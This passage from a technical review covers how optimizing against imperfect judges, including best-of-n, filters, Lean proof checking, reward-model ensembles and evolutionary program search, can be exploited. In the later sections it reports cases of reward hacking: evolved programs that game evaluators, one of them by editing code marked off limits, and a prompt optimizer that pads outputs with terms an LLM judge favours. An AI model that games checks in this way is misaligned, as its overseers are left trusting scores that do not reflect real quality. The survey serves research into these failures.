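| b | 0.800 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| c | 0.960 | 0.665 | 0.557 |
| d | 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.286 |
| e | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.049 |

Multiplying each chance by the output's true quality and adding the results gives an average of

0.106 × 0.50 + 0.557 × 0.90 + 0.286 × 0.40 + 0.049 × 0.10 ≈ 0.67

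which is more than twice the 0.31 of a random draft. With 1,000 draws, the pool contains no *e* with probability 0.995^1,000, or about 0.0067. The winner in that case is almost certainly *d*, so average quality is

0.0067 × 0.40 + 0.9933 × 0.10 ≈ 0.10

Output *d* is also an exploit, but it stops winning once the pool is large enough. It wins 29% of the time with ten draws and 59% with a hundred, but less than 1% with a thousand, because a pool that large nearly always contains *e*, a worse exploit that beats *d*.

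Under judge B, output *a* wins unless every draw misses it. With ten draws, the chance that all of them miss is 0.5^10, or about 0.001, and even then the quality is at most 0.90. Average true quality is therefore below 0.001. With 1,000 draws, it is effectively zero.

| n | Quality, judge A | KL, judge A | Quality, judge B | KL, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
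| 10 | 0.67 | 1.29 | 0.0009 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 5.25 | 0 | 0.69 |

At ten draws, selection by judge A has moved the outputs almost twice as far in KL divergence as selection by judge B. It has also doubled their quality, while selection by judge B has destroyed nearly all of it. Judge B's fault would be much easier to catch, however, because half of all ordinary drafts show it. A test of ten drafts would almost certainly include one of these, but would have only a 5% chance of including *e*.

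Wahi uses the example to compare three ways of optimizing against a judge, which Wahi calls substrates: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising the instructions in its prompt. Each method can reach some set of output distributions within a given budget. If one method can reach everything another can and more, its worst possible overrating must be at least as large as the other's. A particular search might never find that worst case, so this does not establish that the more flexible method will do more harm.

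Simple mathematical stand-ins for the other two methods behave differently from selection. The stand-in for changing the weights flexibly reweights all five outputs. Under judge A, it reaches a quality of 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. The stand-in for prompt revision can only shift probability along one fixed feature, and by a limited amount. It ends at 0.60 under judge A because it cannot concentrate entirely on *e*, but the same limit doesn't prevent quality from dropping to 0.04 under judge B. These stand-ins are too simple to predict which method would be safer in practice.

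The paper also gives one guarantee that applies to all three. If the judge's error, score minus quality, always lies within a range of width *M*, then

change in average error ≤ M × √(KL / 2)

For judge A, the errors run from −0.10 to 0.90, so *M* is 1. The general KL bound for ten draws, 1.40 nats, then allows the average error to grow by up to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is correct but not very useful for ten draws.

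### Filters and false acceptances

A filter accepts or rejects each candidate separately, so an exploit doesn't need to beat anything. Suppose someone draws *n* answers and submits one at random from those the filter accepts. Let *s* be the probability that the filter accepts a single draw, and *a* the probability that the draw is both correct and accepted. Iyengar gives the chance of submitting a correct answer as

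(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The first factor is the proportion of accepted answers that are correct, which sets the ceiling on the success rate. The second is the chance that the filter accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. If a generator is right once in a hundred attempts, and the filter accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, the success rate is 1% with one draw and 44% with a hundred, and levels off at about 50%. By a thousand draws, the pool almost certainly contains a correct answer, but the filter can't separate it from the wrong answers it also accepts.

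In this model, extra draws never reduce quality, but they eventually stop improving it. The maximum quality is much lower when correct answers are rarer. If the generator is right once in 10,000 attempts, 99% of the answers the same filter accepts are wrong.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern when people checked mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The checkers judged 28% to be false positives on problems that yielded an accepted answer within two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Drawing more answers to any one problem doesn't change this proportion, but a larger budget raises it overall because harder problems then also yield accepted answers.

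A second judge may not catch these errors. Two language models rechecked the answers in the hardest group and flagged only 24% and 13% of them as false positives. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight LLM judges.

The same difficulty can develop during a search for new results. *NOVA* (2026) argues that as undiscovered valid results become rare, even a low false acceptance rate can make most of what the search adds invalid.

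### A judge with no exploitable error

If a filter never accepts a wrong answer, its ceiling is 100%, and extra candidates can only help. Proof checkers come close to this. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step. As long as the kernel is sound, a generator can submit millions of bad proofs without raising the risk that a false theorem gets through. The main drawback is the computing time needed to check them.

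In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct within about a day, without anyone needing to read the whole proof. It first confirmed that experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, that dozens of people had compiled the code, that two separate tools had found that the code proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

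People still had to check that the statement was the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would only waste effort, since the false statement has no proof. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be worse, because a generator could prove the wrong theorem and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

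Checking the statement can take a lot of work. Xena mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The post also examines 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code, and finds that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the code's headline theorem was only a corollary from the paper. A reader who checked only that the code passed would have overestimated what it proved.

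The kernel can also have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. A week-old version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers released a fix for the kernel bug an hour after receiving the report.

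Some people worried that AI agents would look for such bugs instead of proving what they had been asked to prove. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not yet seen an agent try this without being told to. He used Claude to build con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that its algorithm cannot accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, points out two remaining risks: the proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent, and the compiler and other software that con-leche runs on could have bugs. A second version, written in Rust, makes it unlikely that such a bug would affect both versions. The communities used both on the Riemann proof.

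The shop cannot write down a formal definition of a good description, so it has no equivalent of Lean for the whole task. It could still check some requirements exactly, such as by rejecting any description that mentions an award not on a complete list of the product's real awards. If the check recognised every mention of an award, descriptions with invented awards would stop winning at any pool size, though the judge's other faults would remain.

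## Best-of-n against reward models: results and gentler selection rules

When the shop has no exact check, it can still change how it uses the judge's scores. Best-of-n always picks the top-scoring output, even if its lead is tiny or the text is odd. Researchers have tried several gentler rules, mostly with reward models as judges. Some of these rules prevent the decline in quality at large *n*, but they usually need extra labels or lose part of the gain from selection. With a good judge, plain best-of-n often does just as well.

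### How quality can change as n grows

Khalaf and colleagues proved that true quality changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which of these happens depends on how true quality varies from the lowest-scoring outputs to the highest. If the top-scoring outputs are worse than those just below them, as with judge A in the five-output example, quality tends to rise and then fall.

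The theorem needs a stronger condition than the paper gives. Suppose an output has quality 1 if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and quality 0 otherwise. The average quality of the winner is then

0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n

This is 0.40 for one draw and 0.61 for three, falls to about 0.05 at 45 draws, and climbs to 0.99 by 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with *n*. The conclusion still holds if quality itself changes direction at most once between the lowest score and the highest. The shop doesn't know whether its judge meets that condition, so it couldn't use a fall in quality between 3 draws and 45 to predict what happens at 5,000.

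### Softer choices and a better n

*Soft best-of-n* draws *n* candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). Every candidate is equally likely to be picked when λ is zero, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n, which picks the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose a pool contains one each of outputs *c*, *d* and *e*, which judge A scores at 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. Best-of-n picks *e*, whose true quality is 0.10. Soft selection with λ = 5 picks the three outputs with probabilities of 18%, 33% and 49%, for an average quality of 0.34. With λ = 0, the average is 0.47. Softer selection helps here because the judge ranks the three outputs in reverse order of true quality, but it would lower quality if the judge ranked them correctly.

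Khalaf and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of others, with mean μ, and keeps the one with the highest score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result has a KL divergence within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. The method is therefore a low-compute approximation of ideal RL with a KL penalty, with only μ to set. But it optimizes the judge's score efficiently even where that score is wrong, and in their experiments true quality still fell when μ was too large.

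Their algorithm *HedgeTune* chooses *n*, λ or μ. For best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Collect outputs that have both a score and a measure of true quality.
2. Convert each score to a percentile *t* between 0 and 1.
3. Estimate the winner's average quality for any *n* by weighting each output's quality by n × t^(n−1), the density of winning percentiles.
4. Find the *n* at which this average stops rising.

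With plenty of labelled outputs from the five-output example, HedgeTune would return *n* = 8 for judge A.

The method depends on those true-quality labels, although the shop would only have to collect them once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge, or a reward model too expensive for everyday use, could supply them, but the result would then be only as good as that second judge. The labels also have to cover the high scores that winners tend to have. With 1,000 draws, 63% of winners come from the top 0.1% of scores, and a random sample of 300 labelled drafts has about a three in four chance of containing none from that range.

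To test these rules, they first deliberately built a fault into a judge. They took 60,000 responses from Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, to a single summarization prompt. The judge was accurate except among its highest scores, where true quality fell as the score rose. Even when the fault was confined to the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true quality than best-of-n from around 50 draws onward.

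A second experiment, closer to practice, followed Gao and colleagues in using a large reward model to measure true quality and training smaller ones to imitate it, in some runs from data with a quarter of the labels flipped. Each small model then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where true quality rose and then fell as *n* grew, HedgeTune found a good *n*, and soft best-of-n could keep quality at its peak with a larger pool. Where quality fell throughout as the score rose, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the judge's scores.

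### Finding good answers and limiting errors

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how far the winner can fall short of a better source of answers. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, their bound for best-of-n is

shortfall ≤ C/n + √(n × ε²)

The *coverage coefficient*, *C*, measures how rare the better source's answers are among the generator's. If the generator is right once in 50 attempts and the better source gives only those correct answers, *C* is 50. The other quantity, ε², is the judge's average squared error on ordinary draws.

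The first term falls as *n* grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because selection can make any output up to *n* times as common. Selection can therefore multiply the average squared error by up to *n*, and the average error can be as large as the square root of the result. If ε is 0.01, the second term is 0.1 for 100 draws and 1, the whole scale, for 10,000 draws.

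A judge comes close to this worst case only if its errors are concentrated on rare outputs that it overrates. But for such judges, Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of *n* makes best-of-n as good as the best possible method. With the best *n*, the bound on its shortfall is roughly the cube root of C × ε², whereas the best possible bound is roughly the square root. For a *C* close to 1 and an ε of 0.001, these bounds are about 0.01 and 0.001. The difficulty is that increasing *n* finds better answers but also makes the pool more likely to contain an output that the judge overrates.

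Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, adds a second setting, β, to limit the errors:

1. Draw *n* answers and score them.
2. Find a cut-off such that the amounts by which scores exceed it, counting zero for scores below it, average β.
3. Give each answer a weight equal to its excess over the cut-off divided by β.
4. Go through a fresh batch of *n* answers, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.
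5. If the batch runs out, return one more random draw.

Suppose the answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, a quarter of them at each score, and β is 0.1. The cut-off is 0.7, because the excesses over it are then 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, the value of β. The weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. In a large batch, the selected answer scores 0.8 about a quarter of the time and 1.0 about three quarters of the time.

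No answer in this example becomes more than three times as common, however many the shop draws. The weights also rise linearly with the score, whereas those of soft best-of-n rise exponentially, so one extreme score has less influence. For a fixed β, the guarantee therefore doesn't get worse as *n* grows. Actual quality can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level. With a well-chosen β, the guarantee matches the best possible one apart from a constant.

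Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a pool of 8,192 answers per problem. For the generator Phi-3-Mini, these were the percentage gains in accuracy over a single random answer, with margins of about one point:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
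| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The new rule kept selection with OASST from lowering accuracy, but accuracy was still roughly that of a randomly chosen answer. Changing the reward model affected accuracy much more than changing the rule. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, since it used the best β for each case while best-of-n had to choose from all 8,192 answers.

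They suspect that tasks with right and wrong answers suit best-of-n unusually well. Their theory gives best-of-n a much better guarantee when no single answer is vastly more common in the better source than in the generator. Correctness tasks meet that condition as long as the generator is right reasonably often. The new rule might have a bigger advantage on tasks where the quality of the whole answer matters, such as writing a sound proof, but they had not tested that.

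### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues keep the rule of taking the highest score and change the score itself. Their "caution" penalty rests on the idea that a reward model is less reliable on text unlike the text it usually sees. A reward model processes text through a series of layers, each of which turns it into a list of numbers. They train a small second network to predict the numbers at one of these layers, using ordinary answers from the generator. The predictions are good for familiar kinds of text and worse for unfamiliar ones. The new score is

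score − strength × squared prediction error

The predictor needs only prompts and the generator's answers to them, without quality labels. Running it takes about as much compute as running the reward model.

In the tests, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers to each problem and OASST judged them. The predictor had seen only GSM8K answers. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning problems from outside mathematics. Each cell gives the peak accuracy and then the accuracy at 512 draws:

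| Test | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model became almost useless at 512 draws, and using the penalty alone worked better than combining the two. The penalty alone picks the most familiar-looking answer, without estimating whether it is right. Its win on both harder tests is stronger evidence that the reward model did badly there than that familiarity is a good way to choose answers.

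In one example, the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step answer about laundry first out of 1,000, although it was wrong and ignored the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer about a pet shop, written in the required format, from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting, which a predictor trained on ordinary answers can recognise without following the reasoning.

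When Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised network as the thing to predict, instead of the reward model's layer, the best accuracy at 512 draws was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their own version in the same test. More accurate predictors also tended to select slightly worse answers, apparently because they could predict unusual text too well. The strength of the penalty also needs tuning, since at a low setting accuracy at 512 draws was 72.5%, barely better than with no penalty.

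The penalty would help the shop most against rare and strange descriptions. If the generator invented an award in one draft in a hundred, the predictor would be trained on many invented awards and might not flag them as unusual. The penalty could also rule out an unusual description that was in fact the best.

### Average quality or win rate

So far, success has meant high average quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) instead uses *win rate*, the probability that the selected output is better than an ordinary draw, with a tie counting as half a win. Developers often evaluate chat models this way because people find it easier to compare two answers than to score one.

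Win rate and average quality can diverge sharply. Under judge A, going from 1 draw to 8 raises both, the win rate from 50% to 77%. With 4,096 draws, average quality is far below that of a random draw, but the win rate is 50%, the same as for random choice. This is because the judge usually picks *e*, which is slightly better than the worthless output *a*, and *a* makes up half of all draws.

Measuring quality by win rate changes the conclusion about best-of-n. Huang and colleagues' proof that it is suboptimal depends on rare outputs that have a large effect on average quality. A rare output has little effect on a win rate, however good or bad it is. Sriraman and Block also measure the judge's error differently, as the proportion of pairs of ordinary outputs that it ranks in the wrong order. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* then has the best possible guarantee, apart from a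 logarithmic factor.

A large *n* can still do harm. The judge's errors could lower the win rate by *n* times the fraction of pairs it orders wrongly, ignoring constants and the logarithm. If the judge gets one pair in 1,000 wrong, 100 draws could lower the win rate by ten percentage points.

Their remedy is to draw *n* outputs, take the top 1/*M* of them by score, and publish one of these at random. When *n* is large, this makes no output more than about *M* times as common as it was before selection, however much *n* grows. The method uses only the judge's ranking, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter.

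For judge A and *M* = 5, the top fifth of a very large pool consists of *c*, *d* and *e* in their ordinary proportions, which gives an average quality of

(0.16 × 0.90 + 0.035 × 0.40 + 0.005 × 0.10) / 0.20 ≈ 0.79

That is higher than best-of-n reaches at any *n*, and a larger pool doesn't reduce it. With *M* = 100, the top hundredth is half *d* and half *e*, and average quality is only 0.25. The shop would still have to find a good *M*, which again requires some measure of true quality.

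Sriraman and Block give proofs but no experiments, and they expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where people don't need protection against a large *n*. Win rate is also a poor guide when some failures are much worse than others. A description that invents an award and leads to a lawsuit counts as one loss, the same as a slightly dull one.

### How good the judge has to be

More training data for the judge can turn selection from harmful to useful. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) shows this with a simulated robot arm. At each step, a scorer chose among *n* noisy copies of the action that a policy trained on demonstrations would have taken. The scorer was trained on either 500 or 2,000 pairs with computer-generated preference labels.

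Taking one noisy action at each step earned a true return of 755 in a drawer-opening task and 878 in a plate-sliding task. With the scorer trained on 500 pairs, selecting among 16 candidates reduced these returns to about 530 and 375, and the plate-sliding return had already dropped with 4 candidates. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action at every *n* tested.

The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Bakshi and Bose tested this with a related planner that drew 256 short plans and carried out their average, weighted towards high scores. A scorer trained on 500 drawer pairs matched 88% of held-out labels, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return.

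Human labels gave an even more misleading result. One author compared 300 pairs of drawer clips, and the resulting scorer had 97% held-out accuracy. When the planner gave nearly all the weight to the top scores, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, but with gentle weighting it opened every time. The trouble seems to have come from 55 pairs that were too close for the person to call, since a planner choosing among similar, reasonable plans depends on such comparisons. When the experimenters ordered all 300 pairs by true return, strong selection opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but when only the clear pairs were in the correct order, it never did.

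Bakshi and Bose tried two remedies that used labels on the planner's own candidates. In the first, they spent half of the 500 labels on episodes the planner had produced with an earlier scorer, and true return under strong selection rose from 504 to 834. In the second, they ranked 100 pairs of the planner's candidates by true return and used the scorer's agreement with this ranking to decide how strongly to select. Each candidate's weight rises linearly with its score above a cut-off, as in InferenceTimePessimism. If the scorer does no better than chance, the planner weights all candidates equally.

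This calibration kept 86–94% of the original policy's return on the two arm tasks and succeeded in every run, so it was safe but produced no improvement there. It also worked less well when people supplied the ranking. The drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs after calibration by the author who had labelled the training pairs, but in all 10 after calibration by the other author. Someone who shares the judge's blind spots can't measure them, and neither could a shop that checked its judge with a similar model.

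### Several reward models instead of one

An *ensemble* uses several judges and combines their scores. It helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's error has a part that all of them share and a part of its own, and the separate parts are independent. Averaging *k* judges gives

Var(average error) = Var(shared part) + Var(separate part) / k

If both parts have a variance of 1, going from one judge to five reduces the total from 2 to 1.2. Adding more judges can't bring it below 1. The shared part also doesn't show up as disagreement between judges, because it moves all their scores together.

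*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining scores from five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models score one text at 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and all score another at 0.32. The first text has the higher average, 0.34 to 0.32, because one model gave it 0.9. Using the lowest score ranks the second text higher, by 0.32 to 0.1, as does subtracting half the variance from the average, by 0.32 to 0.30.

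Their five models used the same training data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. A larger reward model stood in for true quality. With up to 12,500 draws, the ensembles were as much as 30% better than single models on average, and as much as 75% better when the experimenters had flipped a quarter of the training labels. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but the plain average showed some with the flipped labels.

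The ensembles worked less well under RL than under best-of-n. When Coste and colleagues trained the generator with PPO, a standard RL algorithm for language models, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty eliminated it with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality considerably.

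This result is encouraging, but the experiment suits ensembles because its label noise was random, and such noise affects each model a little differently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from real people, whose mistakes may follow a pattern. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, for a total of 25 per task and model size.

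The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but their scores differed much more on the outputs that selection favoured. Two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different candidates from the same set of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining tended to score each other's top candidates too highly. Ensembles did better than single models under both best-of-n and RL, and ensembles with separate pretraining did best.

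Even in those ensembles, the reward models shared errors that generators could exploit. Generators optimized for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those optimized for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants optimized for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one case, all the reward models gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the user. The models had all learned from the same preference data, so separate pretraining could not remove errors that came from the data.

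Combining scores also raises a problem with their offsets. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so all of those scores can be shifted by an arbitrary constant. The shift is harmless with one judge, but if the lowest of five judges' scores is used, the judge with the lowest constant may supply it every time, leaving the other four with no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that kept the scores of each pair centred near zero.

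The better kind of ensemble requires a lot of compute, because pretraining a language model takes far more than turning it into a reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gives one network three output layers, each producing its own score. In tests with PPO, this version avoided much of the decline that a single reward model produced. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that the three scores would share many errors, because they come from the same pretrained network.

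Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among their five scorers underestimated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average score raised the return under strong selection on the drawer task from 504 to 801. But with scorers trained on the human labels, the drawer opened in only 1 of 10 runs under the same rule.

### What each remedy needs

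| Remedy | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller *n* from HedgeTune | True-quality labels, including some for very high scores | Good answers that appear only in larger pools |
| Soft best-of-n | A value for λ, which also takes labels to set well | Some quality whenever the top score is right |
| InferenceTimePessimism | A value for β and scores on a meaningful scale | A little quality with some good judges |
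| Caution penalty | Access to the reward model's layers and a sample of ordinary answers | Good answers that look unusual |
| Random pick from the top 1/*M* | A value for *M* | The difference between the best answer and other high scorers |
| Ensemble | Several reward models, preferably with separate pretraining | Computing time, and some good answers on which the models disagree |
| Calibration on the candidates | About 100 ranked pairs from an independent evaluator | Much of the gain where strong selection would have been safe |

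The shop has fewer options than the table lists. If it rents its LLM judge from another company, it probably can't see the judge's layers, so it couldn't use the caution penalty. It could immediately start picking at random from the top fifth of its drafts, but people would then need to grade some of the published descriptions to find out whether a fifth was a good choice.

No gentler rule helps if the outputs the judge scores highest are both common and bad. Judge B gives its highest score to *a* drafts, which are worthless and make up half of all drafts. Picking at random from the top-scoring half would therefore publish only *a*, and so would using an ensemble whose members all shared that fault. Soft best-of-n would be safe only if λ were zero.

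## Repeated selection, where winners seed the next round

Repeated selection starts each round from the winners of the last, so features that are rare on their own can build up over several rounds into a combination that a single round of best-of-n would almost never contain.

### An exploit in three parts

Suppose the shop's judge badly overrates descriptions that combine an invented award, a made-up quotation from an expert and a false sales figure. Each feature appears in 1% of ordinary drafts, independently of the other two, so one draft in a million has all three. In a single round, the shop would need about 690,000 drafts for an even chance of producing one.

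Now suppose each feature also raises the score by itself, so a draft with more features always beats a draft with fewer. The shop takes the winner of each round and has a program write 100 variations on it. Each variation keeps the winner's features and has a 1% chance of gaining each missing one.

| Features the parent already has | Chance that 100 variations include a new one | Average rounds needed |
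|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 0.99^300 = 95% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1 − 0.99^200 = 87% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% | 1.58 |

Finding the full exploit therefore takes a little under four rounds on average, or about 380 drafts. The chance of finding it in a single round of 380 drafts would be less than 1 in 2,000.

One round of best-of-n makes an output at most *n* times as common. Over several rounds these factors can multiply, because each round's drafts are variations on an earlier winner. Three rounds of 100 drafts allow a factor of up to 100³, or a million, while one round of 300 allows only 300.

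This works only if partial exploits score better than their rivals. If the judge rewarded only the full combination, a draft with one or two of the features would have no advantage, and the shop would again need about a million drafts. If a false sales figure lowered the score on its own, selection would remove it, and the exploit could become harder to reach than with plain sampling.

Genuine progress depends on the same condition. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly edit short programs that decide which parts of a model's stored context to discard. One run started from a program very unlike the good ones. After 500 edits, its best version scored 6.2 points, and it needed 45 to pass the first test.

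*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematician who had similar trouble with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models evolve programs. The score counted how many hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) a construction used, so the search had no way to distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. The mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed adding partial scores for constructions that almost worked. Partial credit helps the search reach good solutions, but it can also lead the search to exploits.

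### Images evolved to fool a classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran this kind of search against learned judges: image classifiers, one trained on ImageNet photographs and another on handwritten digits. An evolutionary program kept the best image so far for each category, changed it randomly, and replaced it whenever a changed version received a higher confidence score. In some runs the program altered pixels directly, and in others it altered a small network that drew regular patterns.

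The program produced images that people could not recognise but that the classifiers labelled with near certainty. With the pattern-drawing method, the median confidence across the ImageNet categories reached 88% after 5,000 generations. Altering pixels directly reached a median of only about 22% on ImageNet. Random changes were enough because confidence is a graded score, so an image that scored even slightly higher as a starfish could be selected and pass that gain to the next generation.

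They then retrained the classifiers with the evolved images as an extra category and ran the search again. The ImageNet classifier's median confidence in the new images fell from 88% to about 12%, but the digit classifier remained easy to fool even after several rounds of retraining. They suspected that patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from simple digits. Retraining can therefore make a judge's faults much harder to find, but its effect depends on what the judge has to distinguish.

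### Searching for programs

In more recent systems, a language model edits a program, an evaluator runs and scores the result, and high-scoring programs become parents of the next ones. The evaluators in the following cases were ordinary code with fixed scoring rules, not learned judges. The cases show how exploits spread under repeated selection, but faults in these evaluators are easier to locate and fix than faults in an LLM judge.

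Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Reward hacking was a frequent problem. One program defined a new type of list and, in a participant's words, "updated the meaning of length". Another said that when the search seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluator, so these programs won by returning results that the evaluator scored incorrectly. A second language model looked for known kinds of loophole before each experiment. It caught many, but new ones still commonly appeared during the runs. Bäuerle and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

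Poudel and colleagues found a simpler fault. Their programs were supposed to discard 88% of the entries in a language model's KV cache, the store of intermediate results for the text it has read. Two of four early runs had a reported score of 95.6, about the same as with no compression. An edit had removed a few characters from the line that selected the best entries, so the programs kept every entry, and the evaluator never checked how many they returned. Once the researchers restored the characters, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. A method from elsewhere in the project scored 84.6.

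In a longer run, the same exploit displaced a legitimate program. That program was the best after 1,073 edits, with a score of about 90.7, but by edit 1,264 a program that kept the whole cache had taken the lead with 95.6. The exploit changed a part of the file that comments marked as off limits, but the software did not enforce this restriction or include it in the instructions to the language model. The search did not keep the legitimate program, and Poudel and colleagues had to go back through the run to find it.

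In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran each of three search methods 40 times on a problem of scheduling database transactions. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared. In two of one method's 40 runs, the best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. Someone who ran that method only once would have had a 5% chance of seeing this exploit.

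Selection then copied the exploit. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that in the worst run, the exploit filled the top 69 places among distinct programs, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. It became the starting point for most of what followed, whereas in best-of-n, an exploit that wins for one product has no effect on the drafts for the next.

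### Prompts and text revised against a judge

A language model can also revise text repeatedly to raise a judge's score. In self-refinement, it rewrites an answer after receiving feedback. In prompt optimization, it rewrites the instructions that another model follows, and the system keeps the version that scores best. Wahi notes that Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) and Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed that such feedback loops can lead to reward hacking without any change to a model's weights. An exploit found while refining one answer may spoil only that answer, but one written into a shared prompt affects every later output, though people can read the prompt and restore an earlier version.

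*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of prompt optimization in a business that reviews contracts and code. In one system, an LLM judge compared a model's explanations for flagging a contract clause with those of human reviewers. The optimizer, another language model, added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of terms the judge favoured. As described in the first section, the pass rate more than tripled, but the model became no more precise at finding defects.

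This case is the closest of these to the shop's, because the judge was learned and the exploit was ordinary-looking text. But according to Wahi, the optimizer identified which keywords the judge scored highly, so it too was a strategic generator rather than one making blind changes. The evidence is also limited, since Wahi's test suites contained between 9 and 100 cases and the pass rates come from single runs.

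Other failures came from the software and data around the judge. In one early trial, an optimizer was rewriting the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings on a five-point scale, and it replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. These 3s happened to have a lower average error than the original judge's ratings (0.92 instead of 0.96), so the system promoted the broken prompt. In another case, a data bug had labelled a faulty contract as compliant. The model correctly flagged the contract, but the optimizer treated this as a mistake and deleted the tax rules that had led to it.

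A single evaluation would have turned each of these faults into one wrong number. Repeated selection built them into the prompt.

### Lucky winners and lock-in

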